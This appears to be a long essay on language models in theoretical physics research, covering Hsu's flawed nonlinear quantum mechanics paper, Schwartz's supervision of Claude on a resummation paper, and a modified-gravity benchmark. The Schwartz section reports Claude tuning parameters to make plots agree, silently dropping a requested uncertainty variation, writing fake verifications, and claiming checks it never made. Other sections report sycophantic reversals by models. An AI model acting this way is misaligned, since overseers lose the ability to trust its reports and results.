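Oppenheim also writes this as a commutator. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of the state in which Alice's spin is up. P commutes with Z, because they act on different spins, but it doesn't commute with H_B. Applying H_B first gives zero. Applying P first gives |↑↓⟩/√2. H_B is then −λZ, and since Z multiplies a down spin by −1, the result is (λ/√2)|↑↓⟩. The commutator is the first result minus the second:

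[P, H_B]Ψ = −(λ/√2)|↑↓⟩.

Oppenheim's manuscript gives λ/2 where the calculation above gives −λ/√2. That calculation uses a normalised state, meaning one rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the result is −λ/(2√2), so a difference in normalisation does not explain the printed value. The error is harmless because the argument requires only a nonzero result. But Oppenheim had used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish the manuscript and simulate a round of peer review, and the version that went online still has the wrong coefficient.

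Changing the Hamiltonian isn't enough to send Bob a signal. A spin that points straight down stays down under −λZ, so Bob would notice nothing. Alice can send a signal by measuring along an axis tilted 45 degrees from the vertical, towards a horizontal direction x. Bob's spin then points up or down along that axis with equal probability, so its component along x is +0.71 or −0.71.

H_B turns a spin around the vertical at a rate proportional to ⟨Z⟩, so the upward-tilted spins turn one way and the downward-tilted ones the other. After a quarter turn, both kinds have a component of +0.71 along the other horizontal direction, y. If Bob measures along y for many pairs, the average is 0.71. If Alice had measured along the vertical instead, the average would be zero. Bob can therefore learn which axis Alice chose and, if they are far enough apart, he can do so before a light signal from Alice could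 reach him. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the rate of turning does not depend on the state, so both kinds of spin turn the same way. Their y components stay opposite, and the average is zero whichever axis Alice chose.

Before the spins turn, Bob's half of the pairs looks completely random whichever axis Alice used. Ordinary quantum mechanics describes both cases by the same density matrix, which is all Bob needs to predict any measurement he could make. The density matrix is no longer sufficient in the nonlinear theory, and Oppenheim considers this a deeper failure than the signalling.

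The Tomonaga–Schwinger condition does not test for any of this. It compares two orders of smooth evolution, and nothing in it represents Alice's measurement, which is not smooth evolution.

### The argument about microcausality

Hsu's second argument could still have supported the conclusion. In linear theories, a single operator U evolves every state in time and preserves commutators. In a nonlinear theory, U depends on the state, so Hsu reasoned that quantities at distant points are not guaranteed to keep commuting. The paper then treats the lack of a guarantee as if it were proof that they stop commuting.

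Kajuri suspected that the operators keep commuting in a local theory, and sketched a reason. Lajos Diósi, a Hungarian physicist who has worked on nonlinear quantum mechanics since the 1980s, supplied a proof in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026). Once the initial state is fixed, the evolution operator U is an ordinary unitary operator, as in linear theories. If A and B commute at the start, then U†AU and U†BU commute later, because UU† = 1 reduces their product to U†ABU. Weinberg's local theory therefore satisfies Hsu's condition at all times.

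Diósi also rejected a supporting argument, taken from the 2014 paper, that nonlinearity instantly entangles distant regions. In the local theory, the Hamiltonian for two separate regions is the sum of one term for each region. If the regions start with separate states, each evolves by itself and they remain unentangled. The signalling that Gisin discovered requires a measurement and spins that are already entangled.

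Diósi's comment also contains an error. It calls the form U†AU, which Hsu had used, "certainly mistaken", but this is the usual textbook form. Diósi used it himself in September 2026 to prove the result more generally, in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because reversing the order of U and U† also preserves commutators.

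Oppenheim takes the spin example to show that Weinberg's theory violates the symmetry of special relativity, but Diósi holds that the equation respects this symmetry and that faster-than-light signals arise only from measurement. On either view, Hsu's condition does not exclude the theory.

Hsu's result for the Kaplan–Rajendran theory now looks doubtful too, although Oppenheim accepted it and Kajuri thought it might be the most important in the paper. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, Fedida and Kent (2026) constructed a nonlinear theory of gravity with the same kind of delay and found that it satisfies the condition. In their theory, the Hamiltonian at x depends on what happened in the past of x, and pushing the slice forward at a distant point y can't change that. The same reasoning should apply to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory if the average value at a past event is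 calculated from the state at that event. Hsu used the current state. If he was wrong to do so, the nonlinear entry in the last row of the table should be "satisfied".

Fedida and Kent also found that their theory does not allow faster-than-light signals if a measurement changes the state only in places that light from the measurement could have reached. Alice's measurement would then not affect Bob's spin immediately, whereas in Oppenheim's example it does. Whether quantum mechanics can be nonlinear and still fit with relativity remains open.

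### Why the paper passed

Someone checking the derivation line by line would have found little wrong with it. The condition follows from the starting equations, and Hsu applied it correctly to the first two theories. In the obvious limiting case, with no nonlinear term, the formula reduces to the known condition for linear theories. The paper also cites Gisin and Polchinski and summarises their result. The error was in how it interpreted passing or failing the condition.

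The instruction to the verifier was badly suited to finding such an error, because a language model told to review each equation can do so faithfully without asking whether the equations answer the question in the introduction. It would have been better to try the condition on a theory where the right answer was already known and where tests of linearity and locality would give different results. A linear theory with an instantaneous force is one example, and the check takes only a few lines. All three of Hsu's examples were nonlinear, so the paper had no comparison of this kind. Weinberg's theory passed, which was a warning sign, but Hsu explained it away with the microcausality argument.

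At least one referee seems to have read the paper with some care, since the notes to Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI* call the Kaplan–Rajendran theory a "referee-driven test case". It was a sensible addition, but it was one more nonlinear theory, so it could not reveal that the criterion tested the wrong property.

Oppenheim also missed the problem at first. In the original version of *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on the blog superposer, Oppenheim called the mathematics technically correct and saw no reason to think the paper wrong, but considered it unnecessary because Gisin and Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. In an update on 7 December 2025, Oppenheim reported that closer inspection had revealed a more serious fault, the mismatch between the condition and the question. Oppenheim knew the Gisin–Polchinski result well and was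 already reading critically, so it is less surprising that referees had missed the fault.

Three leading language models of the time, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. Oppenheim asked each to review the paper, and none identified the error without explicit prompting. GPT-5.1 did point out that the paper added nothing new. Gemini praised it as a breakthrough until Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work, then reversed its assessment. Once told of the flaw, GPT-5.1 replied that Oppenheim's challenge was "exactly the right one". This is poor evidence that it understood the flaw, since a model that tends to please its user might have agreed just as readily with a false objection. Oppenheim does not report how many times each model reviewed the paper or with what instructions, so the results are anecdotal. They do suggest why adding more verifiers of the same generation might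 not have helped Hsu, if they all made the same error.

### Slop, or a promising student's idea

Oppenheim uses "science slop" to mean work that looks plausible and competent but isn't, and that does not advance understanding. The formalism and references look right, so these papers get through review and make important papers harder to find. People write uninteresting papers too, but Oppenheim thinks those at least help to train students and sustain a community that can recognise good work. Language models can't yet filter out the slop, because their judgement changes with what the user tells them. Oppenheim's second example is a paper in *Nature* which claims that classical gravity can produce entanglement. A language model told that the paper contained at least two significant mistakes could not find them, but agreed that the paper was fatally flawed as soon as it was given the critique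 by Oppenheim and colleagues.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of the field, thought Oppenheim was too optimistic. In *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025), Woit writes that fundamental physics has no mechanism for recognising and suppressing worthless papers and is under strong pressure to produce more.

Hsu's paper is only partly evidence for this. It passed peer review with a wrong conclusion, but specialists found the fault within days and published the correct analysis, and Diósi and then Fedida and Kent built on the discussion. Publicity probably explains much of that speed, since Hsu had announced the paper as a milestone and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spread the news. The same fault in an ordinary paper that didn't mention GPT-5 might have gone unnoticed for years before a reader like Oppenheim found it.

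Kajuri was milder, calling it a neat idea to start from the order in which one advances a slice and work out what it implies for nonlinear theories. Kajuri would have been quite impressed by a graduate student who proposed it, and thought the condition might still be useful for excluding some nonlocal theories. But Kajuri faulted the paper for presenting the microcausality argument as conclusive, and raised another objection that GPT-5 had missed. In the 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that in spacetimes of more than two dimensions, evolution between arbitrary slices generally cannot be represented by a unitary operator, even for the simplest field. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation itself may therefore not be well defined.

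Hsu replied under Kajuri's post that Torre and Varadarajan's problem concerns evolution from one slice to a distant one, whereas the condition concerns tiny steps and can fail separately. Hsu told Oppenheim that the new condition excluded the Kaplan–Rajendran theory and might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. That reply depends on the result that Fedida and Kent's reasoning has since put in doubt, and it does not address the local theory that satisfies the condition.

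Oppenheim praised Hsu for being open about GPT-5's part in the work, and without that openness nobody could have traced the idea to its source. However, Hsu disclosed GPT-5's role in the companion article. In the paper's acknowledgements, Hsu reports using language models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", which does not tell readers that the main idea came from one. Hsu also says there that he checked every aspect of the paper and takes full responsibility for it.

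Hsu had also warned of this kind of failure. The companion article compares a language model to a "brilliant but unreliable genius", and The Decoder's report on it adds that even experts can miss the mistakes. Hsu wrote there that such research still needs a human expert, and that non-experts, including doctoral students, would probably produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

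## Winter 2025–26: a Harvard physicist supervises Claude through a particle physics paper

Hsu had struggled to judge advice from a branch of physics he did not work in. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, avoided that difficulty by choosing a problem he was confident he could solve himself. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a research calculation in particle physics and write the paper, while he checked the work. *Vibe Physics*, his March 2026 essay on Anthropic's website, describes in unusual detail what went wrong and how he found out.

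### Three jets and an edge

When an electron and a positron, its antimatter counterpart, collide at high energy, they can annihilate and produce a quark and an antiquark that fly apart. Each turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Sometimes the quark or antiquark emits a gluon, the particle that carries the strong force, and the gluon produces a third jet.

The C-parameter describes the shape of such an event with a single number. Physicists calculate it from three quantities, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which add up to 1 and measure how the momentum is spread over three perpendicular directions:

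C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁).

Two back-to-back jets give C = 0, and particles spread evenly in all directions give C = 1. The momenta of three particles add up to zero, so they always lie in a plane. One of the λs is then zero, the product of the other two is at most 1/4, and C is at most 3/4. C reaches 3/4 when the three particles have equal energies and fly apart at 120 degrees. A larger C needs at least four particles, with some momentum out of the plane.

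Theorists predict how often each value of C occurs with a series in powers of the strong coupling α_s, which is about 0.118 at the relevant energy. The first term comes from events with three particles. It is still well above zero as C approaches 3/4, then drops to zero in a single step. Just beyond the edge, the next term, as a fraction of the height of that step, contains

(α_s/2π)(K ln²c + B ln c).

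Here c = (8/3)(C − 3/4) measures the distance past the edge. K is 17/3 (4/3 for each of the two quark jets plus 3 for the gluon jet), and B is about 7.8. At c = 0.1 the expression equals 0.23, a reasonable size for a correction. At c = 0.001 it equals 4, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber identified this problem in 1997 and called such places Sudakov shoulders.

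Resummation fixes this by adding up the largest terms from every order of the series. When x is large, 1 − x is far from any value between 0 and 1, but it may be the start of the series for e^(−x), which stays in that range for positive x. Similarly, the resummed curve beyond the edge is the height of the step times 1 − R, where R is roughly e^(−x) and x = (α_s/2π)K ln²c. R approaches zero near the edge, so the curve joins the step smoothly.

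Finding all these terms requires a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into simpler parts. A hard function covers the production of the three original particles, a jet function covers each jet, and a soft function covers the low-energy particles emitted between the jets. The formula defines the parts and how they combine, so every later calculation depends on it. Schwartz wanted the second level of accuracy, which requires the right coefficient for ln c as well as for ln²c.

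### Text prompts only

Schwartz first asked several leading language models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then worked with Claude through Claude Code, under rules that allowed him to give only written instructions. He could not edit the files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 had produced from text prompts. He wanted to know whether the kind of instructions one gives a talented second-year graduate student could lead an AI to a good paper.

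The three language models each drafted a plan, and Schwartz had them merge the plans into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote up each task in a separate file that it could consult later. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. After three days Claude had finished 65 tasks and a 20-page draft. By the end the project had produced more than 110 drafts and used 36 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

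The 22 December draft of *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* (Schwartz, 2025) names Claude as second author. It looked professional and the plots came out as expected, but Schwartz had not yet "actually read it."

### Errors he saw by reading

Some of the faults could be spotted without knowing physics. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after doing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, and it later tried to merge two tasks into one. Formulas in the draft differed from those in Claude's notes, and the draft had repetitions and forgotten sections.

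Other errors took an expert reader to catch. Schwartz questioned a term with ln 3 that looked wrong to him, and Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. It had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of finding out why they disagreed. Elsewhere, the draft stated without derivation that a soft gluon always increases C in proportion to its energy. That can't be right for a gluon emitted within the plane of the three jets, because the event stays flat and C can't exceed 3/4. Only momentum out of the plane can raise C above 3/4, and it enters as a square.

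The worst case was a plot with an uncertainty band. The prediction depends slightly on three energy scales, called hard, jet and soft, which a theorist has some freedom to choose. Varying them gives a rough estimate of the size of the terms left out of the calculation. Schwartz had asked for all three variations, but Claude decided that the hard variation made the band too wide and dropped it. Claude then smoothed the curve because it looked uneven. Neither change was visible in the plot, and Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step.

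He also asked Claude to confirm that its formulas gave the right result when expanded in powers of α_s. Several times, Claude produced a "verification" containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. Someone who compares the two documents line by line will easily catch this, but a reader who looks only at the conclusion will be reassured.

### Bugs that the standard cross-checks exposed

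Claude did not know which cross-checks to make, so Schwartz named them one at a time. Each check exposed bugs in the equations or the code. He guessed that a student new to these checks might need two weeks for each, while Claude took about five minutes.

One check was renormalization group invariance. The separate parts of a factorization formula depend on a scale μ, an energy that theorists choose freely. The final prediction can't depend on that choice, so the parts must change with μ in ways that cancel. In the finished paper, Schwartz (2026), *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, part of this condition is a short sum. The 120-degree angles produce a ln 3 in every part, with a coefficient of −2K in the hard function, −4K in the jet functions together, and +2K in the soft function. The jet and soft coefficients add up to the hard coefficient, as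 the condition requires.

Another was the fixed-order limit. Expanding the resummed formula in powers of α_s should reproduce the ordinary series, including the values of K and B that follow from Catani and Webber's work. Claude also compared the logarithms with the simulation program EVENT2, the reference code.

These conditions are tests only if the parts are calculated separately. If someone calculates the hard and jet functions and then chooses the soft function to make the sum right, the sum will be right even when the jet functions are wrong. One of Claude's "verifications" had this fault. In it, Claude stated that the coefficients had been constructed to satisfy the consistency condition. An appendix in the finished paper instead derives the soft function's ln 3 from an integral, and the result agrees with the condition.

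### The formula from another system

After these rounds of correction, the draft was nearly right and Claude found no more errors when asked. But the factorization formula near the start was wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he then needed hours to identify it as the source of the problem. He fixed it with a short instruction, telling Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what depended on it.

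Schwartz doesn't name the other system, but it was probably the thrust or the heavy jet mass, two other measures of an event's shape. He had worked out their shoulders in 2022 with Arindam Bhattacharya and Xiaoyuan Zhang, and Claude's first task was to review their paper. Claude's notes, which Anthropic published as *Detailed Review of the Thrust/HJM Shoulder Paper*, list the paper's factorization formula among the ideas to extend to the C-parameter. If the wrong formula came from that paper, it may have looked natural to Schwartz because he had helped derive the original.

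Much of that formula does carry over. All three measures have the same three-jet arrangement at the edge, so they share a hard function. The jet functions differ. For thrust and heavy jet mass, the mass m of a jet matters, whatever the direction in which its particles spread. For the C-parameter the direction matters too, because a jet that spreads within the plane of the event leaves the event flat. A jet that splits in two contributes

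c = 12 (m²/Q²) sin²φ,

where Q is the total energy and φ is the angle between the plane of the splitting and the plane of the event. The ordinary jet function takes no account of φ.

All later results, including the resummed curve, the comparison with the simulation and the uncertainty band, used the factorization formula. A checker could have compared each step with the one before it and found the algebra correct.

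The plots could also look right, as a simplified example shows. Averaging over φ puts the ln 3 into the jet functions. Suppose this ln 3 were missing and the rest of the calculation were correct. K would stay the same, but B would be −4.6 instead of 7.8. Apart from a constant, K ln²c − 4.6 ln c is the correct expression with c/3 in place of c. The resummed curve would be stretched sideways by a factor of about three, but it would still leave the step smoothly and fall away, as a physicist expecting a smooth shoulder would want. Rescaling c by a factor of three would bring the logarithms back into agreement with the simulation and hide the error. Schwartz does not report that Claude made this change, but Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. The correct final plot looks much like the earlier one.

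### The log(4π) that three language models missed

For the final round of checking, Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. If all three agreed, the calculation was usually correct. But when he went through the pages himself, he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them seemed able to apply a procedure called MS-bar subtraction correctly, and they couldn't deal with a leftover log(4π).

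The procedure deals with integrals that are infinite in four-dimensional spacetime. Theorists calculate them in 4 − 2ε dimensions, where they are finite, and let ε go to zero at the end. A typical result contains

1/ε − γ + ln 4π + ln(μ²/Q²),

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. The first term becomes infinite as ε goes to zero. Minimal subtraction, or MS, removes only that term. Modified minimal subtraction, or MS-bar, also removes −γ + ln 4π, which are by-products of changing the number of dimensions. Either convention is allowed, but anyone who uses one for the soft function and the other for the jets leaves a ln 4π behind, which is about 2.5.

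A subtraction error can do more harm in the jet and soft functions than in this example because they also contain 1/ε² terms. Changing the number of dimensions multiplies such a term by (4π)^ε, which produces a ln(4π)/ε term as well as a constant. The error can therefore change how a function depends on μ.

Checking units can't reveal a stray ln 4π or a missing 2π. A ln 4π term often belongs in the middle of a calculation, but an expert in the field knows to be suspicious if it remains at the end. GPT and Gemini shared this error, so they did not provide an independent check. All three language models had presumably learned the procedure from much the same textbooks and papers, which differ in where they put the factors of 4π and often skip the subtraction.

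### Slips in the published derivation

Schwartz writes that after many cross-checks he can confirm the final plot. The derivations around it are less reliable. In the version dated 7 January 2026, the argument for the jet formula above swaps two directions. As printed, sin φ multiplies the part of the splitting within the plane of the event, and the argument keeps only that part, yet the paper concludes that splittings within the plane contribute nothing. Both the conclusion and the formula are correct, but they don't follow from the printed steps. The conclusion holds because C can't exceed 3/4 in a flat event. The formula holds because C exceeds 3/4 by 1.5λ₃ when λ₃ is small and the other two are nearly equal, and working out λ₃ for a split jet gives the same 12 sin²φ.

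A second slip affects K, the coefficient in the most important term. In the expression that determines it, the printed jet functions contribute 4K and the printed soft function contributes −4K. These add up to zero, but the paper gives the total as −8K. A few lines later, the paper gets K, the value known since 1997, from a step whose prefactors should give 2K. The paper's renormalization group equation requires the soft function to contribute −8K. With that correction, the total is −4K and the later step gives K.

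This slip may not have affected the final curve, whose main behaviour comes from the renormalization group equations. But it makes the comparison with Catani and Webber weaker than it looks, because the printed calculation reaches their number only because two errors cancel. In a third place, two versions of the same expression differ by a factor of 4/3. All of these problems remained after more than 110 drafts, with an expert checking every step. The paper also corrects a misprint in an older published formula for the curve below the edge, so errors of this kind are not unique to AI.

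### What the remedies could and couldn't do

The most productive remedy was having language models check one another. They caught errors in each other's work, and GPT solved the hardest integral, whose solution Claude then incorporated. Keeping separate task files also helped, because Claude was better at looking things up than at remembering them. But it still reverted to textbook conventions when the project used different ones, even after Schwartz had made it write the project's conventions down.

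Schwartz also added a rule to Claude's standing instructions that prohibited using phrases such as "this becomes" or "for consistency" to skip steps. Claude had to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. He found that such instructions helped a little but not enough, and Claude still reported verifying things it had not checked.

Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz repeated the request to check until it found nothing new. This works for errors that Claude can recognise, but Claude kept accepting the faulty factorization formula. When Schwartz kept pressing, Claude would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former particle theorist who runs the blog 4 gravitons, makes a similar point in his post *Make No Mistakes*. He argues that repeatedly rechecking a text with the same knowledge leaves some errors in place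 and can turn correct passages into wrong ones.

Schwartz put Claude at the level of a second-year graduate student. He estimated that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. These are one person's guesses about a problem he had picked as suitable. In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), the physicist Douglas Natelson noted that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", since the essay appears on Anthropic's site and recommends a subscription. That is a good reason to doubt the tenfold speed-up, but less reason to doubt the list of errors, which makes Anthropic's product look worse.

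### An exact formula for gluons

Another particle physics result from the same winter took much less effort to check. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability of a given collision. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on how it spins relative to its motion. Textbook arguments suggest that if exactly one gluon has minus helicity, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", meaning in the simplest diagrams, which have no loops.

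The argument rests on counting factors of momentum. With a convenient description of how the gluons are polarised, a nonzero amplitude for n gluons would need n such factors, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2. When the momenta line up in a special way called half-collinear, that description breaks down and the amplitude need not vanish. This alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, both of which theorists use as mathematical tools.

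The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, by which point the formula had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case where the minus gluon decays into all the others, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Apart from standard factors, it is a product of n − 2 terms of the form

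½(±1 ± 1),

with signs that depend on the momenta. Every term is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the product. An internal OpenAI system based on GPT-5.2 then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.

The physicists Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* They confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a 1988 method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. They also tested it against several identities that any such amplitude must obey.

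One of these, Weinberg's soft theorem, can be checked quickly. When the energy of one gluon (the "soft" gluon) goes to zero, the amplitude must become ½(s + t) times the amplitude for the remaining gluons, where s and t are signs that depend on the soft gluon and its two neighbours. If the soft gluon is last in the list, conservation of momentum makes the final factor of the proposed product exactly ½(s + t), and the factors before it are the same formula for one gluon fewer. Repeating the test for most of the other gluons takes more work but is mechanical.

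An exact formula is wrong if it disagrees with the recursion at all, for instance by giving 0 for a set of momenta where the recursion gives 1. Schwartz's prediction has an uncertainty of 15 to 20 percent near the edge, so a 10 percent error there could go unnoticed. Comparing the prediction with the simulation doesn't rule out such an error, because the resummed curve includes terms that the simulation leaves out, and the two should differ. The paper also uses the simulation to supply the remainder that resummation doesn't predict, which can hide a wrong constant.

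An approximation also involves deciding what to leave out. Schwartz's factorization formula depends on a decision about which properties of a jet matter near the edge, and correct algebra can't show that the decision was right. The checks that exposed bugs in his project mostly tested exact relations within the approximate calculation, such as the cancellation of ln 3.

A wrong formula might satisfy every identity it is checked against, so the gluon paper needed its proof as well. The same group soon extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026).

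The week of checking also can't be compared directly with Schwartz's two weeks, which included doing the calculation. The gluon paper contains no prompts or outputs, so readers can't tell whether the AI made errors like Claude's along the way. Von Hippel complained that outsiders couldn't tell how much the physicists had contributed or whether the 12-hour run had succeeded on the first try. He thought guessing the general formula from the simplified cases was fairly easy, and compared the 12-hour run to several months' work by an unusually bright student.

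In September 2026, Claude completed a much larger exact calculation that von Hippel had set as a challenge on his blog. Von Hippel describes the calculation in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), and he later remarked in *It Got to My Field* (2026) that the problem happened to be "particularly easy to verify". By October, Schwartz had also turned to exact calculations, presenting a toolkit for them in *Claude-shaped science* (2026).

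## Spring 2026: missing background equations that did not change the answer

The wrong factorization formula in Schwartz's project distorted every result that depended on it, so the error could be traced from its effects. But a fault in the starting equations can also leave the final answer correct, and a checker who compares only answers will then miss it. Hell and Thiele, physicists at the University of Tokyo, found several such cases in May 2026 and had to decide whether to count them as successes.

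### Nine problems in modified gravity

Galaxies grew from small ripples in an almost uniform early universe. Anyone who proposes a change to Einstein's theory of gravity therefore has to work out which ripples the new theory allows and whether they are stable. A general method exists, but the details depend on the theory, and the algebra is long.

The recipe starts from the action, a single expression from which all the equations of a theory follow. The physicist splits each quantity into a smooth background and a small disturbance, then expands the action in powers of the disturbance. The terms with no disturbance yield the background equations, which determine how the smooth universe evolves. The terms with one power cancel if the background obeys those equations. The terms with two powers form the quadratic action, which governs how the disturbances move. It separates into parts for scalar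 disturbances (such as variations in density), vector disturbances (which swirl), and tensor disturbances (gravitational waves).

The final expression should contain only the theory's degrees of freedom, the disturbances that can move independently. In Einstein's theory, the quantity that describes spacetime has ten components, but only two degrees of freedom remain, the two polarisations of a gravitational wave.

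Eight of the nine test problems came from a family of theories that Hell had helped to introduce in 2025, so Claude could not have seen the solutions. A typical action was

(M_P²/2)(R − 2Λ) + ½σ²(m² + f(R)).

Here R is the curvature of spacetime, Λ the cosmological constant, M_P a constant that sets the strength of gravity, σ an additional field, m another constant, and f an unspecified function. The rate of change of σ does not appear, so the equation for σ is σ(m² + f(R)) = 0. Either σ is zero or the curvature satisfies f(R) = −m². These two solutions, or branches, can have different disturbances. Hell and Thiele included such branches as traps and were surprised that Claude found most of them.

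Claude Opus 4.6 wrote commands for Maple, a program that does algebra exactly, and read Maple's output before writing the next command, for up to 100 turns. It attempted each problem once with each of four sets of preparatory material. One set contained ten worked examples covering standard theories, and another contained three broad examples chosen from those ten. For the tailored set, Hell and Thiele replaced one of the three with an example aimed at the mistakes they had seen so far. The last set described the recipe in words, without code.

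| Material given to Claude | Length in tokens | Passes out of 9 | Passes with background equations missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 60,000 | 5 | None reported |
| Three broad examples | 18,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Three tailored examples | 24,000 | 7 | None reported |
| Written instructions only | 2,000 | 3 | 3 |

With one run per problem, a difference between five and seven passes could be due to chance. The low score for written instructions looks more reliable, since Claude also restarted Maple nine times per problem on average, compared with about twice in the other sets. Sometimes it hardly used Maple and tried to reason its way to the final expression.

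Most of the failures were of three kinds. The first involved higher derivatives. Theories with an f(R) term can produce equations with fourth time derivatives, and the standard fix is to replace a second derivative with a new variable. The action then needs a Lagrange multiplier term that forces the new variable to equal the derivative it replaced. Claude made the substitution but left out the multiplier. That omission accounts for three of its four failures with ten examples.

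Claude also misread the phrase "flat background". Hell and Thiele meant empty, static spacetime, but Claude often took it to mean an expanding universe whose space is flat. In one run it solved the static problem correctly, judged the result too trivial, and then solved a different problem. The tailored examples removed this misunderstanding but introduced another error. None of them included a disturbed field other than gravity, and Claude forgot to disturb σ in both of its remaining failures.

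### Five passes without the full background equations

Hell and Thiele, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, graded each run as a pass or a fail. A run failed if its set-up was wrong. Missing or misused background equations made it fail only if they changed the result. A run that reached the correct result but overlooked a subtlety passed.

The best-known account of this scheme's leniency is probably Yanjiang's (2026) forum commentary, *When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity*. Yanjiang writes that "in one case" Claude left out the background equations entirely and still passed, because the missing terms did not affect the result. The paper supports the main point but differs on the details.

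The three broad examples included two such cases, the vector and the tensor disturbances of the theory shown above. Hell and Thiele describe the background equations in both as "overall unsolved/ignored", and write that this did not affect the final expression "too much". That claim is weaker than both Yanjiang's version and their own rule, which requires that the result not change. They add that the same omission could easily have led to a wrong result in a more complicated problem.

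The three passes with written instructions had a similar gap, because Claude never computed the full set of background equations. In one of them, the action in Claude's closing summary also differed by a factor of ½ from the action it had derived earlier. The summary was right, so the correct answer did not follow from the derivation. In the other two, Claude had again mistaken a static background for an expanding one, which had counted as a failure with the three broad examples. Hell and Thiele do not explain why these two still passed. Perhaps the misreading didn't matter here because Claude had set σ to zero.

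Five of the 20 passes therefore started from incomplete equations. If those five had counted as failures, Claude would have passed only 15 of the 36 attempts, and none of the attempts with written instructions.

It is normal to leave the background unsolved for a while. With ten examples, Claude got stuck on the background equations of the same vector and tensor problems, derived the quadratic action with the background left abstract, and then checked whether the background equations simplified the action. In the later runs, Claude's mistake was that it never returned to the background equations.

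Gravitational waves in Einstein's theory illustrate what can go wrong. Let H be the expansion rate of a universe that contains only a cosmological constant, and h the strength of a weak gravitational wave. Besides the expected terms, the quadratic action contains one proportional to

(2Ḣ + 3H² − Λ)h²,

where the dot means the rate of change. A term in h² without derivatives looks like a mass, as if gravitational waves travelled more slowly than light. One of the background equations states that the bracket is zero. A physicist who uses that equation finds ordinary massless waves, and one who forgets it can report a discovery.

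The worked example for a scalar field includes a cross-check for this kind of omission. The user solves the background equations, substitutes the result into the terms with one power of the disturbance, and confirms that these terms vanish. This is a strong test for scalar disturbances, but it can't detect the omission for vector and tensor disturbances, because in a uniform universe the symmetry of space removes the one-power terms whether or not the background equations hold. The two runs that did not use the background equations were a vector and a tensor problem, so both would have passed the cross-check.

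### A field in an expanding universe

A simpler calculation shows how an omitted term can be harmless in one problem and ruinous in the next. Take a field φ that fills space evenly and is too weak to affect the expansion of the universe. Its potential energy is V(φ), and the size of the universe relative to some starting time is a, so the expansion rate H is ȧ/a. The background equation is

φ̈ + 3Hφ̇ + V′(φ) = 0,

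where V′ is the slope of the potential. The equation resembles that of a ball rolling in a bowl, and 3Hφ̇ acts as friction. The expansion drains energy from the field, so its oscillations shrink.

Now add a small ripple δφ with wavenumber k, which is large for short wavelengths. The slope of the potential at φ + δφ is approximately V′(φ) + V″(φ)δφ. Subtracting the background equation leaves

δφ̈ + 3Hδφ̇ + (k²/a² + V″(φ))δφ = 0.

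The background enters this equation through a and through V″, the curvature of the potential at the current value of φ. If an agent gets the second equation right but drops 3Hφ̇ from the first, its background field oscillates without losing energy.

For the potential V = m²φ²/2, the error does not affect the ripples. V″ equals m² for every φ, so the second equation is the same for the correct and the faulty background. A grader who checks only the ripples will find them exactly right.

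For V = λφ⁴/4, V″ is 3λφ², and the ripples depend on how large the background oscillations are. Multiplying the background equation by φ̇ shows that the energy density ρ changes at the rate −3Hφ̇². When the field oscillates many times while the universe expands only slightly, the average of φ̇² in this potential is 4ρ/3. So ρ falls at the rate 4Hρ and is therefore proportional to 1/a⁴. At the peak of an oscillation, all the energy is potential energy, which is proportional to the fourth power of the amplitude, so the amplitude falls as 1/a.

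In the faulty version the amplitude stays constant, so the average of V″ is four times too large after the universe has doubled in size. After a tenfold expansion, it is a hundred times too large, and ripples of long wavelength oscillate about ten times too fast. The average of V″ should shrink in proportion to k²/a². Because it doesn't, k²/a² gradually becomes negligible in comparison, and ripples of very different wavelengths end up behaving alike.

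The cross-checks that come to mind first all pass the faulty version:

- **Units.** Each term in the background equation has the units of the field divided by time squared. Removing one term leaves the others consistent.
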